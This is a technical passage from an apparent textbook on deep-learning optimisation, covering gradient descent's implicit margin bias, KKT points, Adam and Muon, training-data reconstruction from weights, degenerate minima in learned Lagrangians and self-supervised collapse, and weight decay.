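Dividing the margin by ‖θ‖^L gives the normalised margin, which also depends only on the direction. To find the direction where it is largest, we look for the shortest parameter vector that classifies every training example with margin at least 1:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every example i.

The two problems are equivalent because a vector in a direction with normalised margin γ reaches margin 1 at length γ^(−1/L), which is shorter when γ is larger. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that a large margin bounds a linear classifier's error on new data. Similar bounds exist for neural networks, but it is unclear whether they are tight enough to explain how well real networks predict.

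### The direction of the weights

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied training after the logistic loss, summed over the examples, falls below ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A single wrong prediction adds at least ln 2 to this sum, so at that point the network classifies every example correctly. They proved that the loss then goes to zero, the length of θ goes to infinity, and every limiting direction of θ is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem. The proof covers gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps), and ordinary gradient descent if the network is smooth in its parameters.

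The KKT conditions of the margin problem require

θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ),

where no λᵢ is negative and λᵢ is zero unless yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ) is exactly 1. To see why training leads there, take the exponential loss e^(−y·f), which the logistic loss approaches when y·f is large. The downhill direction is the sum of yᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ) with weights e^(−yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ)). If the direction of θ has settled, θ can only keep growing along itself, so it must be a positive multiple of this sum. Up to scale, the weights are the multipliers. If two examples have y·f equal to 100 and 110, the second has a weight e^10 ≈ 22,000 times smaller, and the ratio grows with θ. In the limit only the examples with the smallest y·f keep a positive multiplier, as complementary slackness requires.

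This sketch assumes that the direction converges, which Lyu and Li didn't prove. They constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks made of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. They proved that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges. Their theorem assumes only that the loss gets below the threshold, and it holds for any network width and any starting weights.

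Convergence is extremely slow. Lyu and Li showed that ‖θ‖ grows like (log t)^(1/L), so doubling the norm of a two-layer network's weights means increasing the total training time from t to roughly t⁴. When they trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss shrank brought the margin to 0.0012, with a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

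Two papers extend the theorem. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) covers SGD on networks with kinks, a case that Lyu and Li had left open. If the normalised margin doesn't shrink to zero, every limiting direction of the weights is that of a KKT point. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) covers networks that become nearly homogeneous as their weights grow. With the activation z³ + z, for example, the z³ term dominates for large weights, so the limiting direction is that of a KKT point of the margin problem for z³.

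Every solution of the margin problem is a KKT point. This follows from the Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification, which holds because scaling up θ increases every yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ). For a linear classifier, the constraints are linear, so every KKT point is also a solution and gradient descent finds the largest margin. The constraints of deeper networks are not convex, so a KKT point may not have the largest margin.

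### A KKT point that is not a local minimum

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give a counterexample with four weights. The network outputs w₁v₁x₁ + w₂v₂x₂, so it has two hidden neurons without activation functions, each connected to one input. The only training example is x = (1, 2) with label +1. The margin problem is

minimise ½(w₁² + v₁² + w₂² + v₂²) subject to w₁v₁ + 2w₂v₂ ≥ 1,

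and stationarity requires

w₁ = λv₁, v₁ = λw₁, w₂ = 2λv₂, v₂ = 2λw₂.

The point w₁ = v₁ = 1, w₂ = v₂ = 0 satisfies all the conditions with λ = 1, and its objective is 1. Setting w₂ = v₂ = ε and shrinking w₁ and v₁ to √(1 − 2ε²) keeps the output on the example at 1 but lowers the objective to 1 − ε², so points with a lower objective exist arbitrarily close by. At ε = 1/√2 the first neuron's weights are zero and the objective is ½. This is the global minimum. Since wv ≤ ½(w² + v²), the constraint requires the objective to be at least ½.

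The second neuron could achieve the same margin with smaller weights because its input is twice as large. However, the equations for w₂ and v₂ hold for any input when both weights are zero. The point fails the second-order test from the section on constraints because the Lagrangian has curvature −1 in the direction in which w₂ and v₂ grow together. But the convergence theorem guarantees only the first-order conditions.

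The two classifiers can predict opposite labels on new data. For the input (2, −1), the KKT point outputs 2 and the global minimum outputs −½.

Gradient flow that starts at w₁ = v₁ = 1, w₂ = v₂ = 0 keeps the second neuron at zero forever. If w₂ and v₂ start at 0.01 instead, they stay equal to 0.01·w₁², so they eventually overtake the first neuron's weights, and the direction of the weights converges to the global minimum. They catch up only when all four weights reach 100, where the output is 30,000 and the loss is about e^(−30,000). With a fixed learning rate, the time needed to get there is a number with more than 13,000 digits. When the loss has fallen to 10⁻¹³, w₁ is 5.5 and w₂ is still 0.3. So a KKT point that training avoids in the limit can still describe the network whenever someone might use it.

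### Which networks reach the largest margin

Vardi and colleagues determined, for several architectures, whether the limit of gradient flow must be a global minimum of the margin problem, must be at least a local minimum, or may be neither.

| Network | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | global | neither |
| One hidden layer, some connections missing | neither | neither |
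| One hidden layer, no shared weights, no neuron with all-zero input weights | global | neither |
| One hidden layer, no shared weights, every neuron has a nonzero input on every example | global | local |
| One hidden layer with shared weights, as in a convolution, nonzero inputs | neither | neither |
| Two or more hidden layers, some connections missing, nonzero inputs | neither | neither |

Most of these counterexamples need a starting point that Vardi and colleagues chose by hand. The exception is a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden neurons and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose that one neuron starts active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the other starts inactive on both. The inactive neuron never changes. The active neuron must classify both inputs, which point in nearly opposite directions, so its input weights end up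 pointing between them. The KKT point has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, so half the squared norm of the parameters is 4.

With one neuron for each input, the objective would be 1.94. If the second neuron supplies only a tenth of the output on one input, the objective falls to 3.90, and any smaller share also lowers it. Replacing ¼ by 1/100 in both inputs raises the objective at the KKT point to 100, while the global minimum is about 2. Shrinking this number further makes the gap arbitrarily large.

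Random starting weights lead to this failure with positive probability. If the direction of each neuron's input weights is uniformly random, then, counting both ways of assigning the roles, the probability is about 0.6% for the inputs with ¼ and about 0.001% for the inputs with 1/100. In this family, the largest gaps are therefore the least likely to occur.

**Assumptions that restore optimality.** In the four-weight example the trouble came from a neuron with zero weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that for linear networks with one hidden layer and no shared weights, this is the only possible trouble. Their proof replaces each neuron's weights by the product of its input and output weights. In the example, a product u costs at least |u|, so the problem becomes

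minimise |u₁| + |u₂| subject to u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 1,

which is convex. The bad point u = (1, 0) isn't a KKT point of this problem. The equation for u₁ requires λ = 1, while the kink of |u₂| at zero allows 2λ to be at most 1.

They argue that the assumption is reasonable because trained networks often have no zero neurons. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, since the global minimum in the example also has a zero neuron. No KKT point in the example uses both neurons, because one would need λ = 1 and the other λ = ½.

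ReLU networks need the stronger assumption that no neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example, and even then the limit may be only a local minimum. With three weights in each product, no such assumption is enough. For example, suppose the input is (1, 1) and all six weights start at 1. By symmetry the two products stay equal, and half the sum of the squared weights is 1.89 at the limiting KKT point. Every weight is nonzero there, but splitting the output 60:40 between the products instead of 50:50 lowers this value to 1.88, and using one product alone lowers it to 1.5.

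### Adam, Muon and other margins

Developers rarely train large models with plain gradient descent. The usual choices are Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately, and more recently Muon, which rescales each weight matrix's update as a whole. Each optimiser has its own margin problem, with a different norm for the length of θ.

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. If length is instead measured by the largest change in any single parameter, the fastest step changes every parameter by the same amount, opposite in sign to its gradient. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves that the limiting directions of steepest descent in any norm are KKT points of the margin problem in that norm.

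Adam and Muon aren't exactly steepest descent, because they use running averages of past gradients. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that with a decaying learning rate they come close enough to it for the result to carry over:

| Optimiser | Length of θ in the margin problem |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | square root of the sum of squares |
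| Adam | largest absolute value of any parameter |
| Muon | largest spectral norm of any weight matrix |
| Muon for matrices, Adam for the rest | the larger of the two lengths, with Muon's multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's |

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

An earlier proof showed that Adam favours the ordinary Euclidean margin. Adam divides its updates by the size of recent gradients plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As the loss goes to zero, the gradients become smaller than the constant, and Adam behaves much like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi leave out the constant because it is usually negligible throughout real training runs.

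In the four-weight example, the margin problem for Adam's norm has its global minimum where all four weights equal 0.577, so the network outputs (x₁ + x₂)/3. It classifies the input (2, −1) as +1, whereas the network at the global minimum for the Euclidean norm classifies it as −1. The point w₁ = v₁ = 1, w₂ = v₂ = 0 remains a KKT point under Adam's norm, with λ = ½, although its objective value is three times the minimum.

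Gronich and Vardi assume that the network is smooth in its parameters, which excludes ReLU, and that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin. They checked the second assumption by training two-layer networks to separate odd from even digits in 2,048 MNIST images. For every optimiser, the cosine similarity between the current weights and the final weights was above 0.99 throughout the second half of training. Among the optimisers compared, Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm, and Adam and a related sign-based method did so in theirs. ReLU networks showed the same pattern, although the theorem doesn't cover them. (A later section treats Muon with weight decay.)

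### Recovering training data from the KKT equations

A KKT point satisfies exact equations even if it does not have the largest margin. Vardi and colleagues proved that at a KKT point of a linear network of any depth, each layer is the best possible given the others, so any improvement has to change at least two layers at once. In the four-weight example, w₂ and v₂ have to change together.

The stationarity equation θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ) also ties the weights to the training data. Anyone who has the trained network knows θ, and the unknowns are the training examples and their multipliers. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) used this equation in an attack, described in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. They start from random candidate inputs and adjust the inputs and their multipliers to minimize the gap between the two sides of the equation, with penalties for negative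 multipliers and for pixel values outside the valid range.

The attack was tested on two ReLU networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and trained on 500 images for a million steps of gradient descent. One network separated vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, and the other separated odd from even digits in MNIST. From the weights alone, the attack recovered dozens of slightly noisy but clearly recognisable training images. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million parameters, each giving one equation, while the 500 images and their multipliers amount to 1.5 million unknowns. By this count, there are more than enough equations.

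Complementary slackness limits which training examples the attack can find, since an example with y·f above the margin has a zero multiplier and drops out of the equation. The good reconstructions were of images on or near the margin. More training images made the attack harder.

Counting the equations doesn't show whether they determine the training data. In the four-weight example, the equations at w₁ = v₁ = 1, w₂ = v₂ = 0 reduce to λx₁ = 1, which leaves x₂ free. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Data Reconstruction* that for a fully connected linear network with one hidden layer, the equations determine only the sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ, and for the activation z² only a matrix of second moments. With z³ or a higher power, the equations almost always determine every example with a nonzero multiplier, if the inputs are linearly independent vectors of length 1 and the network is wide enough.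 For z³ and inputs with d coordinates, the network needs at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons. For MNIST images, with 784 pixels, this is 307,720, about 300 times the width of Haim and colleagues' networks.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the equations have infinitely many solutions. As long as the same neurons stay active, ∇f(x; θ) changes linearly with x. An example x with multiplier λ therefore contributes the same as two fake examples, x + u and x − u, with multiplier λ/2 each. If the training inputs don't span the whole input space, the fakes can be arbitrarily far from the real data. For example, if one pixel is zero in every training image, the neurons' weights on that pixel are zero too, because the weights are combinations of the training images. The fakes can then have 1,000 and −1,000 there without changing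 any neuron's input.

In their experiments, the attack reached objective values between 330 and 332 from starting points at very different scales, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting scale moved further from the scale of the data. When they added 5 to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images without adjusting the attack for the shift, reconstruction failed entirely.

Haim and colleagues found that longer training improves the reconstructions, while Refael and colleagues conclude that it makes the attack less reliable, because the fakes can move further from the data as the network approaches a KKT point. These findings are compatible because Haim and colleagues used the known range of valid pixel values, which excludes distant fakes, and the more exact equations from longer training then help. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*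 (2026) uses prior knowledge in a similar way, with an algorithm that exploits low-dimensional structure in the data. This structure creates ambiguity for an attacker who doesn't know it.

Even when the equations determine the data, solving them is a non-convex problem with its own bad stationary points. Shen and colleagues escape some of these points by splitting a candidate example into copies that move apart, much as splitting a neuron can turn a bad minimum of the training loss into a saddle. Their method improved several existing attacks.

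*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such attacks are still limited to training sets of at most a few thousand examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks. *ImpMIA* therefore uses the KKT equations for an easier task, identifying which examples in a given pool were in the training set.

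Gronich and Vardi leave open whether the attacks work on networks trained with Adam or Muon. The objective would have to change, because Adam's norm replaces θ on the left side of the stationarity equation with a vector that is zero except at the parameters with the largest absolute value. The attacker doesn't know the vector's entries at those parameters.

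## Objectives whose global minimum is useless

Training could miss the best solution in the margin problem, but with some other objectives it can reach the global minimum and still produce a useless model. A sufficient condition doesn't help here, since it would only prove that the useless model is optimal.

### Fitting a Lagrangian to observed motion

When we derived the Euler-Lagrange equation, we knew the integrand F and looked for the path. In mechanics the problem is often the reverse. Someone records how a system moves and wants an F whose Euler-Lagrange equation the motion satisfies, because solving that equation then predicts new motions. Physicists call F the Lagrangian of the system. (It is a different object from the Lagrangian of a constrained problem.)

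For a weight on a spring, F = ½x′² − ½x² gives the correct equation, x″ = −x. For a general F(x, x′), the equation is R = 0, where

R = ∂²F/∂x′² · x″ + ∂²F/∂x∂x′ · x′ − ∂F/∂x.

An obvious way to learn F is to represent it by a neural network and minimise the average of R² over measured values of x, x′ and x″, but a constant F is a global minimum of this objective and permits every motion. All derivatives of a constant F are zero, so R is zero for any data, and an average of squares can't be negative.

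Constants aren't the only such solutions. For F = x·x′, R = x′ − x′ = 0 on every path. The integral of x·x′ over time is ½x(T)² − ½x(0)², so it is the same for all paths with the same endpoints. A function whose Euler-Lagrange equation holds for every path is called a null Lagrangian. With one coordinate and no explicit dependence on time, the null Lagrangians are exactly the functions c + g(x)·x′.

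With perfect measurements the true F has zero loss, as the constants do, but with noise its loss is higher than theirs. For example, if the weight is at x = 1 and the measured acceleration is −1.1 instead of −1, the true F has R = −0.1 and a loss of 0.01, while a constant still has a loss of zero. Halving F divides the loss by four, so gradient descent can reduce the loss just by shrinking F.

Two papers describe the problem and give different remedies. *Training Structured Mechanical Models by Minimizing Discrete Euler-Lagrange Residual* (2021) requires the mass matrix, the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the velocities, to be positive definite. This excludes a constant F, whose mass matrix is zero. *Variational Learning of Euler-Lagrange Dynamics from Data* (2021) adds a term to the loss that penalises trivial solutions.

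Offen (2025), in *Machine learning of continuous and discrete variational ODEs with convergence guarantee*, chose normalisation conditions that he could prove do not exclude the true Lagrangian. At one chosen position and velocity, F and its derivative ∂F/∂x′, the momentum, must have given values. At one combination of position, velocity and acceleration that never occurs in the system, some component of R must equal a given nonzero number.

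No generality is lost, because many Lagrangians describe the same motion. Replacing F by ρF + g(x)·x′ + c, with ρ ≠ 0, only multiplies R by ρ when there is one coordinate. (With several coordinates, the added term has to be the time derivative of some function of position.) The three free choices are enough to meet the three conditions. For the spring, suppose we want a value of 1 and a momentum of 1 at x = x′ = 0, and R = 2 for a weight that sits at rest at x = 0 but accelerates at rate 1. Then

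F = x′² − x² + x′ + 1

meets all three conditions, and its equation is still x″ = −x.

The last condition excludes every null Lagrangian, because R is zero everywhere for those. Offen also proves that any F satisfying the equation on all true motions is then non-degenerate, meaning that its equation determines the acceleration, and that the conditions uniquely determine the equation and the energy. These results assume that the system has no alternative Lagrangians, which give the same motions without being related as above. Generic systems with two or more coordinates have none, but simple systems can. For example, motion in a straight line at constant speed satisfies the equation of F = x′⁴, which is 12x′²x″ = 0. That equation holds for any acceleration when x′ = 0, so it doesn't determine how an object at rest will move.

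In practice Offen drops the condition on R, because choosing the component in advance could exclude some Lagrangians or scale the model badly. He suggests checking afterwards that R isn't zero on non-motions. The remaining two conditions allow null Lagrangians such as 1 + x′. His model is the smallest function, in a certain norm, that has R = 0 at every data point and meets these two conditions. With the kernel he uses, the candidate functions include no polynomials except zero, which rules out null Lagrangians because they are polynomials in the velocity. The prescribed value and momentum must not both be zero, or the smallest function is zero.

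R is linear in F, so the problem is convex and its solution comes from a system of linear equations. Offen proves that as the data points fill the region of interest, the solutions converge to an F that satisfies the equation on all true motions there. He tested the method on two coupled springs, starting from displacements of 0.2 and 0.1. With 300 data points, the predicted motion was off by about 0.1 after 100 time units, a large error for a motion this small. With 80 points, it was largely wrong. A version that uses positions at successive time steps instead of velocities and accelerations kept the error within 0.00043 with 300 points.

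Constraining F at a single point may not be enough when F is a neural network. In *Learned Lagrangian Models of PDEs via Euler-Lagrange Residual Minimization*, Zhornyak, Forgoston and Hsieh (2026) add penalties that push F and its momentum towards 0 and its mass towards 1, all at the origin only. This was sufficient for a vibrating string, where all ten random starts converged, but for a double pendulum the mass matrix still collapsed. With finitely many data points, F can have the right mass at the origin and still be nearly constant wherever there are data. For the double pendulum they therefore gave F the form ½x′ᵀM(x)x′ − V(x), with M constructed from a matrix factor so that it has no negative eigenvalues.

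An older approach, the Lagrangian neural network, solves R = 0 for the acceleration and compares it with the measured value. Shrinking F doesn't change the predicted acceleration, so it doesn't lower the loss, and dividing by the mass matrix pushes training away from nearly singular ones. But training is unstable. When Zhornyak and colleagues ran the published code on the string, only about 5 to 10% of random starts reached a test loss below 1.5.

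Offen and Ober-Blöbaum (2023), in *Learning of discrete models of variational PDEs from data*, learn a discrete Lagrangian for waves on a grid of points in space and time. The discrete Lagrangian is a function of the wave's heights at neighbouring grid points, and its Euler-Lagrange equation links each height to the next one in time. Solving for the next height with Newton's method requires inverting S, the mixed second derivative of the discrete Lagrangian with respect to the present and next heights. To keep S from becoming singular, they penalise the average of ‖S⁻¹‖² over the data. This penalty is infinite for a constant Lagrangian, because S is then zero. *Learning mechanical systems from real-world data using discrete forced Lagrangian dynamics* (2025) uses a related device, a logarithmic barrier on the determinant of such a matrix.

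The penalty also determines the scale of the Lagrangian. Multiplying the Lagrangian by ρ multiplies the data loss by ρ² and divides the penalty by ρ², so the best ρ makes the two equal. In the wave experiment they ended at 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. If a model fitted the data exactly, the total loss would keep falling as ρ grew and would have no minimum. A second version of the penalty avoids this by dropping to zero once S is far enough from singular.

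The network had 160 parameters and was trained on 80 simulated waves. On a new starting wave of height 1, its largest error was 0.057 over the time span of the training data, 0.34 over 20 times that span and 1.41 over 100 times. A smaller test shows the penalty's effect, which these runs don't. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum fitted a network f(x) to the value 0 at four points. Without a penalty, the network became almost flat, and with a similar penalty on small slopes, it crossed zero steeply at each point.

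### Representations that collapse

Self-supervised learning trains an image network without labels. The training program makes two views of each photo, for example by cropping it in different ways, and the network turns each view into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the two embeddings z and z′ similar by minimising the average of ‖z − z′‖². A network that gives every image the same embedding, a failure called representation collapse, has a loss of exactly zero. A useful network can rarely match that loss, since two crops of a photo don't contain quite the same information.

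As a simple example, suppose the two views are numbers x and x′, each with variance 1 across images and with correlation 0.9, and the embedding is w·x. The loss is 0.2w², and its only minimum is at w = 0.

**Variance and covariance.** VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation) adds two penalties. For embeddings with d coordinates, computed over a batch of images, they are

v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + 0.0001)),

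c = (1/d) Σ_(j≠k) Cov(zⱼ, zₖ)².

The variance term v is positive whenever a coordinate has a standard deviation below about 1. The covariance term c keeps the coordinates from all carrying the same information. Both terms are computed for each of the two sets of views. The default weights are 25 for the distance between views, 25 for v and 1 for c.

At collapse v is 0.99. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that with any positive weight on such a penalty, the collapsed solution is no longer a global minimum. This can hold for every weight only if some other representation has an arbitrarily small prediction error. The small model has none, so there the weight matters. With a weight β on v, the loss is

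0.2w² + β(1 − √(w² + 0.0001)) for w up to about 1.

The minimum is still at w = 0 when β is below 0.004. At β = 0.01 it is at w = 0.023, which is nearly collapsed. When β is 0.4 or more, the minimum is at w of about 1. VICReg's default corresponds to β = 2.

The slope of this loss at w = 0 is zero for every β, so collapse is still a stationary point, but for β above 0.004 the loss falls on both sides of it. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) shows that exact collapse is also a stationary point of its objective, but offers no guarantee of recovery from it. *Centroid Spectral Coupling* (2026) proves that a constant output is not a local minimum of its loss as a function of the embeddings. It notes that training could still get stuck there, because gradient descent changes the network's weights and not the embeddings directly, although collapse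 never occurred in its experiments.

Another remedy leaves the loss unchanged but blocks part of its gradient. SimSiam adds a small network, the predictor, which is trained to predict the second view's embedding from the first view's. Training treats the second embedding as a fixed target, so no gradient flows through it.

In the small model, let the predictor multiply by p, so that the loss is half the average of (p·w·x − w·x′)². Ordinary gradient descent changes w at the rate −w(p² − 1.8p + 1). The bracket is never below 0.19, so w shrinks to zero. With the gradient blocked, the rates are

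−pw(p − 0.9) for w and −w²(p − 0.9) for p.

Both rates are zero at p = 0.9 for any w, so solutions without collapse now exist. They also keep w² − p² constant. A run from w = 1 and p = 0.5 ends at p = 0.9 and w = 1.25, where the loss is 0.148. The true gradient with respect to w is 0.24 there, so the run ends at a point that isn't stationary for the loss, and the result is useful only because the run never reached the global minimum.

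But a run from w = 1 and p = 1.5 collapses: w reaches zero when p is 1.12. If we remove the predictor by fixing p at 1, w changes at the rate −0.1w and collapses from every start. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) removed the predictor from SimSiam itself. The features' standard deviation never exceeded 0.02, and by about step 150 the network kept only about 5% of its initial linear regions, the pieces of input space on which a ReLU network is linear. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) analyses a larger solvable model with a shared projection head and likewise finds that blocking the gradient makes non-collapsed solutions possible.

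**Matching a whole distribution.** VICReg checks only means, variances and covariances. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) prove that no finite number of such moments determines a distribution. In one of their examples, which is shaped like an X, the first coordinate follows a standard normal distribution and the second equals the first or its negative, depending on a coin toss. Both variances are 1 and the covariance is zero, so this distribution satisfies VICReg's penalties, although the second coordinate adds only a sign.

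Their penalty, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings towards a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. They argue that this shape is the best one when nobody knows in advance what the embeddings are for. A theorem of Cramér and Wold makes the test manageable: if the projections onto every line are standard normal, so is the whole distribution. SIGReg therefore picks random directions, projects the N embeddings in a batch onto each, and computes

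N ∫ |(1/N) Σⱼ e^(itxⱼ) − e^(−t²/2)|² e^(−t²/2) dt,

where the xⱼ are the projected values. The sum is an estimate of the characteristic function, which determines a distribution completely, and e^(−t²/2) is its value for a standard normal. If all the xⱼ are zero, the integral is 0.41, so a collapsed batch of 128 scores 52. A batch that really is normal scores about 1.06 on average.

The full loss is a weighted average of this penalty and the distance between views, with a suggested weight of 0.05 on the penalty. It needs no predictor, blocked gradient or teacher network (a slowly updated copy that supplies the targets). According to Balestriero and LeCun, removing the predictor and the teacher from earlier methods leaves accuracy at chance level. With LeJEPA, a large vision transformer reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet when they trained only a linear classifier on its frozen embeddings. About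 50 smaller networks of eight kinds reached 91.5 to 95% on a ten-class subset. Across many runs, the rank correlation between the training loss and accuracy was about 85%, so a lower loss again usually means a better model.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives conditions under which the global minimum of such an objective is good. It assumes that N independent, normally distributed variables generate the images, and that each variable's values in the two views have correlation ρ. It proves that, if the embeddings also follow a standard normal distribution, the average squared distance between views is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, with equality only if the embedding is a rotation or reflection of the true variables. Nonlinear distortions increase the distance because they weaken the correlation between views. A linear function of a variable keeps correlation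 ρ, whereas a purely quadratic one has ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. For ρ = 0.9, the average squared distance per coordinate is 0.2 for the linear function and 0.38 for the quadratic one.

This proof uses only the covariances, so a constraint like VICReg's would be enough in this idealised world. If both conditions hold only approximately, the embedding is still close to a rotation. But among the worlds considered, which have independent variables and additive noise, only those with normally distributed variables give the guarantee. The result also concerns only the global minimum and doesn't show that training reaches it.

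Outside that setting, a model can achieve a perfect SIGReg score even though its embeddings of context don't help to predict what follows. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) constructs text embeddings whose overall distribution approaches the normal target, so SIGReg's penalty vanishes, while the embedding of a passage becomes independent of the embedding of its context. The penalty depends only on the overall distribution, so it doesn't measure the relationship between a passage and its context. The prediction loss does, but it has its own difficulty with language, because many continuations of a text are reasonable and the best single prediction is the average of their embeddings.

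### Networks trained to satisfy a differential equation

A physics-informed neural network represents the unknown solution of a differential equation. Its loss is the squared error in the equation at chosen points plus the squared error in the initial data. Zhornyak and colleagues remark that this training often needs strong prior knowledge of the solution to succeed. One reason is that many equations have a trivial solution, such as zero, that satisfies them everywhere and conflicts only with the initial data.

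The equation u′ = u with u(0) = 0.01 has the solution 0.01·e^t, which is about 220 at t = 10. If the program checks the equation only at t = 1, 2, …, 10, then a smooth function that starts at 0.01, falls to zero before t = 1 and stays there has a loss of exactly zero. It is a global minimum but is wrong at every point the program checks.

Checking the equation at all times removes this exact tie, but a near-tie remains. The curve 0.01·e^(−t) starts at the correct value but fades toward zero. Its squared error, integrated from 0 to 10, is only 0.0002, while the true solution has zero error and ends 220 higher. The fading curve also satisfies the Euler-Lagrange equation of this loss, u″ = u, violating only the natural boundary condition at t = 10. Raising the end of the curve lowers the loss at a rate of just 0.0000018 per unit, so training can easily stall there.

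Training on a short interval first helps. If the interval ends at t = 1, the corresponding rate is 0.015, about 8,000 times larger. Once the network is accurate there, its value at t = 1 becomes the initial value for the next interval. Building the initial value into the network doesn't help, for instance by using 0.01 + t·N(t), where N is the network's output, because the fading curve also has the right initial value.

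Offen and Ober-Blöbaum (2023), in *Learning discrete Lagrangians for variational PDEs from data*, dealt with the same kind of trivial solution when they searched a learned wave model for travelling waves, which keep their shape as they move. They adjusted a wave's speed and its shape, written as a sum of sines and cosines rather than a network, to minimise the squared error in the equation. The zero wave solves the equation exactly, so they added the penalty exp(−100‖U‖²), where ‖U‖ measures the size of the wave. The penalty equals 1 for the zero wave and is negligible for waves of ordinary size. In the longer paper they instead penalised any departure of the squared size from 1. Fixing the size rules out no nonzero wave shape, because this equation is linear and any multiple of a solution is also a solution. Starting from a distorted version of the true wave, the search found its speed to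 within 0.0009.

### What each remedy guarantees

| Remedy | Guarantee | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the degenerate solution by a constraint | No allowed solution is degenerate in the excluded way | Solutions that meet the constraint and are nearly degenerate elsewhere |
| Penalise it | With a large enough weight, the global minimum lies elsewhere | The degenerate solution can remain a stationary point, and the penalty may shift the useful solution |
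| Change the training dynamics | None in general, because the global minimum is unchanged | The result depends on the starting point |

A constraint is safest when someone has proved that every useful solution can meet it, as Offen did for Lagrangians. A penalty needs no such proof, but its weight has to suit the problem, as in the small model with β = 0.01. Changing the training dynamics is hardest to analyse, though SimSiam's blocked gradient worked well in practice before there was much theory for it.

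Detecting any of these failures requires a measurement other than the training loss. For a learned Lagrangian, one can compute R on motions that the system never follows and check that it isn't zero. For embeddings, the standard deviation across images reveals a complete collapse within the first few hundred steps. For a differential equation, a single value measured at a late time distinguishes 0.01·e^t from a curve that has decayed to zero.

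## How weight decay selects among solutions

The penalties in the previous section each target one kind of useless solution, whereas weight decay is a general-purpose penalty that developers add to almost any network. In *Structure Preserving Deep Learning*, Celledoni, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2020) write training as minimising the average loss plus a regulariser R(θ) that penalises unwanted solutions. In basic weight decay, R(θ) = (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. Below, "data loss" means the average loss alone and "penalised loss" means the average loss plus this term.

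### One minimum out of many

In the two-weight model, which outputs a·b·x, every point on the curve ab = 1 minimises the data loss, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The penalised loss is

½(ab − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

On the curve, the penalty is λ at (1, 1) and about 50λ at (10, 0.1), so it breaks the tie. Stationarity requires

b(ab − 1) + λa = 0 and a(ab − 1) + λb = 0.

Multiplying the left equation by a and the right one by b and subtracting gives λ(a² − b²) = 0, so a = b or a = −b. With a = −b, only the origin solves the equations. With a = b, the solutions are the origin and, if λ is below 1, the two points a = b = ±√(1 − λ). The penalised loss at these two points is λ − λ²/2, which is less than the ½ at the origin. As λ shrinks to zero, the two minima approach (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the points of the curve closest to the origin.

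The Hessian eigenvalues at these minima are 2(1 − λ) and 2λ. Both are positive, so the minima satisfy the second-order sufficient condition, which fails at every point of ab = 1 without the penalty. The penalty also introduces a small error, because the output is 1 − λ instead of 1.

Selection can be slow because the curvature along the old valley is only 2λ. In the limit of small steps, a² − b² shrinks at the rate 2λ regardless of the data. Starting from (10, 0.1) with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, a² − b² takes about 46,000 steps to fall from 100 to 0.01.

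**Least squares.** The same thing happens in linear models, where the penalised problem is called ridge regression. Minimising ½‖Xw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖² leads to

(XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy.

XᵀX has no negative eigenvalues, so adding λ > 0 to each makes them all positive, and the penalized problem has exactly one solution. As λ goes to zero, this solution approaches the shortest of the least-squares solutions. In the first section, the model a·x + b·x² fitted the example (1, 1) with any a + b = 1. The penalty selects a = b = 1/(2 + λ), which approaches (½, ½). The shortest solution can still be wrong. For the input 3, the limiting model predicts 6, while the true rule in that example, "output equals input", gives 3.

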